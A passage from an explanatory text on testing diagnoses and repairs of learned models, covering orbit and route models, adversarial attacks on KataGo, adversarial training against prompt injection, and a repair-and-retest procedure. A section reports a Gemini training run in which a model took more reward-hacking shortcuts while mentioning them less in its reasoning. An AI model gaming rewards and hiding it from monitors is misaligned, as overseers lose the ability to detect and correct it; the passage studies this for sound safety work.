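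The network learned the bins' positions only roughly. Liu and colleagues looked for a weighted sum of each bin's 768 numbers that would give its true position. The best one had an $R^2$ of 0.86, and it turned a circular orbit into four blurred clouds. A network needs accurate distances to calculate gravity, which falls with the square of the distance.

To find out what would help, the researchers trained small networks on a simpler problem, a point moving back and forth along a line. With $D$ training tokens and $V$ bins, the error in the learned positions followed

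$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\,\frac{V^{1.33}}{D^{1.15}}$$

According to this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for the same quality. Making embeddings longer than about eight numbers gave no further benefit. With 7,000 bins, extra data helped less as the dataset grew, while cutting the number of bins to 128 helped dramatically. But using too few bins makes each one too wide. In the original experiment, each of 128 bins would have covered 0.78 AU, more than three-quarters of the Earth's distance from the Sun.

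The score of 0.86 isn't conclusive by itself. It covers only the embeddings, and the orbit model's predictions were so precise that it must have had finer information about positions somewhere.

Giving the model coordinates as ordinary numbers avoids the problem, because nearby positions then start out similar. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues suggest that this was because bins reduce a separate problem, the buildup of small errors when a model predicts many steps ahead and has to use its own predictions as input. Bins limit these errors by rounding each prediction to an allowed value. Without bins, a model that continued an orbit for 50 steps often predicted that the planet would fall into the sun or fly off to infinity.

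The remedy was to add random noise to the past positions during training while still asking for the correct next one:

$$L = \sum_i \left\| r_{i+1} - f(r_i + \sigma\epsilon_i,\, \ldots,\, r_0 + \sigma\epsilon_0) \right\|^2$$

Here $r_i$ is the true position at step $i$, $f$ is the network's prediction, each $\epsilon_i$ is a random draw, and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. For orbits whose longer radius was between 0.5 and 2, $\sigma = 0.1$ worked best. With well-chosen noise, ordinary numbers beat bins at every dataset size, but without noise they could lose to bins on large datasets. A developer who replaced the bins without adding noise might therefore have concluded that the bins were harmless.

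### The better predictor used the other theory

Even after both repairs, the model didn't learn Newton's theory. The remaining suspect was its long context, the number of past positions it could see. In Newton's theory, a planet's next position depends only on its current and previous ones:

$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + a_t\,\Delta t^2$$

Here $a_t$ is the acceleration due to gravity, and $\Delta t$ is the time between observations. The first two terms give the position the planet would reach if no force acted on it. A model given only two positions has to calculate the effect of gravity to improve on that prediction, but a model given 100 can fit an ellipse to them and continue along the curve, as Kepler might have done.

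Liu and colleagues varied the context and used linear probes to read out the force and the dimensions of the ellipse. The table gives the approximate $R^2$ of the best readouts.

| Context | Force | Ellipse | Error in predicted orbits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | 0.9 | Higher |
| 100 positions | 0.9 | 0.998 | Lower |

The long-context model represented ellipses very accurately and was better at the task it was trained for. The researchers think this is because fitting a curve to many points makes the prediction less sensitive to noise. Shortening the context is therefore a reasonable repair for someone who wants to calculate forces, but not for someone who wants to forecast familiar orbits. Liu and colleagues also speculate that the Newtonian model would perform better in situations unlike its training data.

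Their setup was simpler than the original one. Each system had one planet, observations came at a single fixed interval instead of two, and the star's mass never changed. The constant mass matters most for the repair, because two positions show where a planet is and how fast it is moving, but not how strongly its star pulls on it. In the original data, where stars had different masses, a model would need at least a third position to infer that pull.

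The evidence also relies on linear probes. When the star's mass is constant, the force depends only on the planet's position, which the model receives as input, so a probe may recover the force fairly well even if the model has learned little. A more convincing test would be the fine-tuning task that the original model failed.

### Testing a diagnosis with a temporary repair

Retraining a model is expensive, so it helps to find out first whether the diagnosis is wrong. Researchers can sometimes do this by correcting the suspected fault by hand and seeing whether the failures stop.

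Beckmann and colleagues did this with the Manhattan model trained on random walks. They believed it lost track of the taxi because its internal signal for the current intersection sometimes became too weak. Intersections have overlapping representations, so a wrong one could then become more active than the right one. To test this, they strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every move, without retraining the model.

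| Test | Before | With a stronger position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Routes without an illegal turn | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Successful trips with adversarial detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression | 0.524 | 0.691 |

All three results support the diagnosis, but not equally. The share of routes with an illegal turn fell by about two-thirds, while the share of failed detour trips fell by only about a quarter. Some of those failures had other causes. The unmodified model made an illegal turn on 25.6% of detour trips but failed on 36.9%, so on about 11% it made only legal turns and still didn't arrive.

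This correction needs the taxi's true position at every step, so it isn't a practical repair unless another program tracks the taxi. It is useful because it shows which permanent repair to try. Beckmann and colleagues suggest training on the situations where the signal weakens most, late in long trips.

### Training methods tested on Manhattan routes

Other researchers have tried to improve the Manhattan models by changing what they learn to predict. An ordinary transformer can look back at every earlier token, so it has little need to summarize the past in a single state. Teoh and colleagues encourage it to do so by adding a small network that predicts the transformer's next internal state from the current one and the next token:

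$$\hat h_{t+1} = p(h_t,\, x_{t+1})$$

Here $h_t$ is the internal state after $t$ tokens, $x_{t+1}$ is the next token, and $p$ is the small network. Training rewards the transformer for making $\hat h_{t+1}$ close to the real $h_{t+1}$, which is easier if $h_t$ already contains the relevant information about earlier tokens. The transformer doesn't need the small network after training.

The new method raised the share of valid routes on unfamiliar trips from 97.0% to 98.7%, improved compression by 0.06, and helped routes stay valid after detours. The standard model and the new one both made legal next turns 100% of the time. The researchers also trained a model to predict several future tokens, each with its own output. It matched the new method on random detours, but its compression was no better than the standard model's. The two methods seem equally good if the only goal is routes that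 stay valid after detours.

The size of the benefit varies. When Beckmann and colleagues compared two smaller Manhattan models, adding next-state prediction raised compression only from 0.523 to 0.556 and success with adversarial detours from 77.5% to 78.5%. But it made the street connections much easier to read from the model's activations, raising a probe's accuracy from 81.9% to 94.8%. In language models with 1.3 billion parameters, Teoh and colleagues found that the better of two versions of their method had an average benchmark score of 59.2%, compared with 58.8% for ordinary training, while the other version made no difference.

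Training a model to predict several tokens ahead can also introduce a new fault. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* illustrates this with two paths, A–C–E and B–D–E. The training data never include a move from A to D. But C and D both lead to E, so a model that learns to predict two steps ahead becomes more likely to move from A to D. On an artificial street network, predicting four tokens instead of one raised the average probability of the illegal shortcuts tested from about 0.002% to 0.013%.

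The study's remedy is to tie each long-range prediction to the internal state that the model reaches when it follows the real path. This lowered the shortcut probability to about 0.008%. The researchers then trained models on the shortest Manhattan routes, with these results:

| Measure | Next token only | Four tokens, tied to real path | Eight tokens, tied to real path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid routes | 99.3% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
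| Compression precision | 0.108 | 0.135 | 0.143 |
| Distinction precision | 0.357 | 0.327 | 0.285 |
| Distinction recall | 0.210 | 0.213 | 0.201 |
| Valid routes with 1% detours | 69.2% | 72.7% | 73.3% |

Accuracy and compression both improved slightly, but distinction precision fell, so a larger share of the differences the model drew between states were false. Someone who measured only compression would have missed this. These changes are all small compared with the effect of training on random walks instead of shortest routes, so a developer who can change the training data should probably try that before changing the objective.

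### Repairs that moved the weakness

A repaired Go model, unlike a repaired model of Manhattan, faces opponents who can look for its remaining weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to exploit KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any person. The programs weren't good at Go in general, but they won more than 97% of their games against KataGo by provoking it into serious blunders. Human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help.

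This weakness looked easy to repair because it was known and specific, and even novices can learn to defend against it. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defenses.

KataGo's developers had already tried one of them, starting a small share of training games from positions that showed the weakness. The retrained program never lost to the original opponent. But Tseng and colleagues then trained that opponent further against the new version, using only 8% as much computing power as the defense, and the opponent won 92% of games.

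The researchers then alternated attack and defense for nine rounds. The final program lost only a few percent of its games to opponents it had already faced, but an opponent that was trained further beat it 90% of the time. Another opponent, trained without access to the intermediate versions, won 81% of games and used less than 5% as much computing power as the defended program. The defense did help when the program had more time to compute its moves. At the highest setting tested, the opponent that had won 90% of games won only 42%, though this is still a very poor result for the program because that opponent plays ordinary Go badly.

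Most of the successful attacks were variations on the original one. People could see the resemblance and respond the same way each time, but the program had apparently learned to handle particular examples without learning what they had in common.

The third defense tested whether KataGo's weakness came from its convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small patches. Tseng and colleagues trained a professional-level Go program that used a vision transformer instead, and the same kind of attack beat it too, which is strong evidence against that diagnosis. They now suspect the training process, in which a program plays only against itself and may never reach the positions that would expose its mistake.

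A similar thing happened to a network that identifies errors in quantum computers. In *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), retraining cut successful attacks on the network's main weak point by 96%, from 36,610 to 1,339. A new attacker, trained from scratch, then found a different weak point, which accounted for most of its successes. The retraining also lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs from about 96% to 94.5%.

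Repeated attack and defense can still be worthwhile. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes training language models this way against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads. The models became steadily more robust on tests kept out of training, and training the attacker against several models at once produced more varied attacks. But this robustness score is an average over a set of tests, while the Go defenses failed against opponents trained to beat the finished program. Raising the average helps reduce everyday failures, but it doesn't show how hard a determined attacker would have to work.

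### A correction that hid the behavior

A repair can also make a failure harder to see. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts, or reward hacking, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). But signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

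If there were 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, the number of unmentioned ones would have risen from about 11 to 46. Someone who monitored only the model's wording would have thought the problem was shrinking, because the number of mentioned shortcuts would have fallen from about 89 to 80.

In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. This suggests that the penalty caused the drop, but the evidence is limited. The affected run was small and wasn't part of any released model. Google cites the result as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

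The reasoning had been a way to detect shortcuts, and the penalty made it a training target. The chess models that learned to report the board had a milder version of this problem. Their reports became nearly perfect, but their play barely changed. Once developers train a model to do well on a check, they need another check to tell whether the underlying behavior has improved.

### A procedure for repairing and retesting

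Consider again the invented model that miscalculates group refunds when one passenger has a discount card. The developer could proceed as follows:

1. State the suspected cause precisely enough that it could be wrong. For example, the model may be applying one passenger's discount to the whole group.
2. Predict new results from it. If four passengers paid \$50 each, less 20% for the one with a card, the correct refund is \$190. If the suspected cause is right, the model should answer \$160. It should also get the refund right when all four passengers have cards, and it may make a similar mistake when one of them pays a child's fare.
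3. Try the cheapest repair that addresses the cause. This might be a calculator or a clearer instruction, especially if a newer model will soon replace this one. If the model answers \$170 instead of \$160, the developer should revise the diagnosis before repairing anything.
4. Retest on unseen cases from the same failure mode. These should include different group sizes, fares and wording, because changing only the passengers' names would mostly test memory.
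5. Retest nearby cases that used to work, such as single passengers with cards and groups without them.
6. Search again for failures in the repaired model. The searcher should be free to look for new kinds of mistake, and the developer should record how much effort it takes to find one.

The developer should compare individual answers on the nearby cases as well as totals. Suppose the old model got 480 of 500 cases right and the repaired one gets 478. That net loss of two could mean the repair fixed 18 cases and broke 20 others. If most of the 20 involve the same kind of ticket, the repair has created a new failure mode.

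The developer should use one set of tests to choose a repair and a second set, kept out of both training and choosing, to measure it. A repair chosen for its test results can look better than it is, even if the model never trained on those tests. Suppose a model fails on 20% of cases and the developer tries 20 repairs, none of which has any effect. If the developer tests each one on a separate random sample of 100 cases, the best will typically show a failure rate of about 12% or 13% by luck alone.

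The untouched set should include different kinds of check. For the refund model, these could be final amounts from a fare calculator, pairs of questions that must have the same answer, and real customer complaints. If the developer trained the model to explain its calculations, better explanations wouldn't be enough to show that the refunds were right, but the developer could check the amounts against the fare calculator. When a repaired model fails one of these tests, it may be sensible to train on the failure, but the test then becomes training data and someone has to write a new one to replace it.
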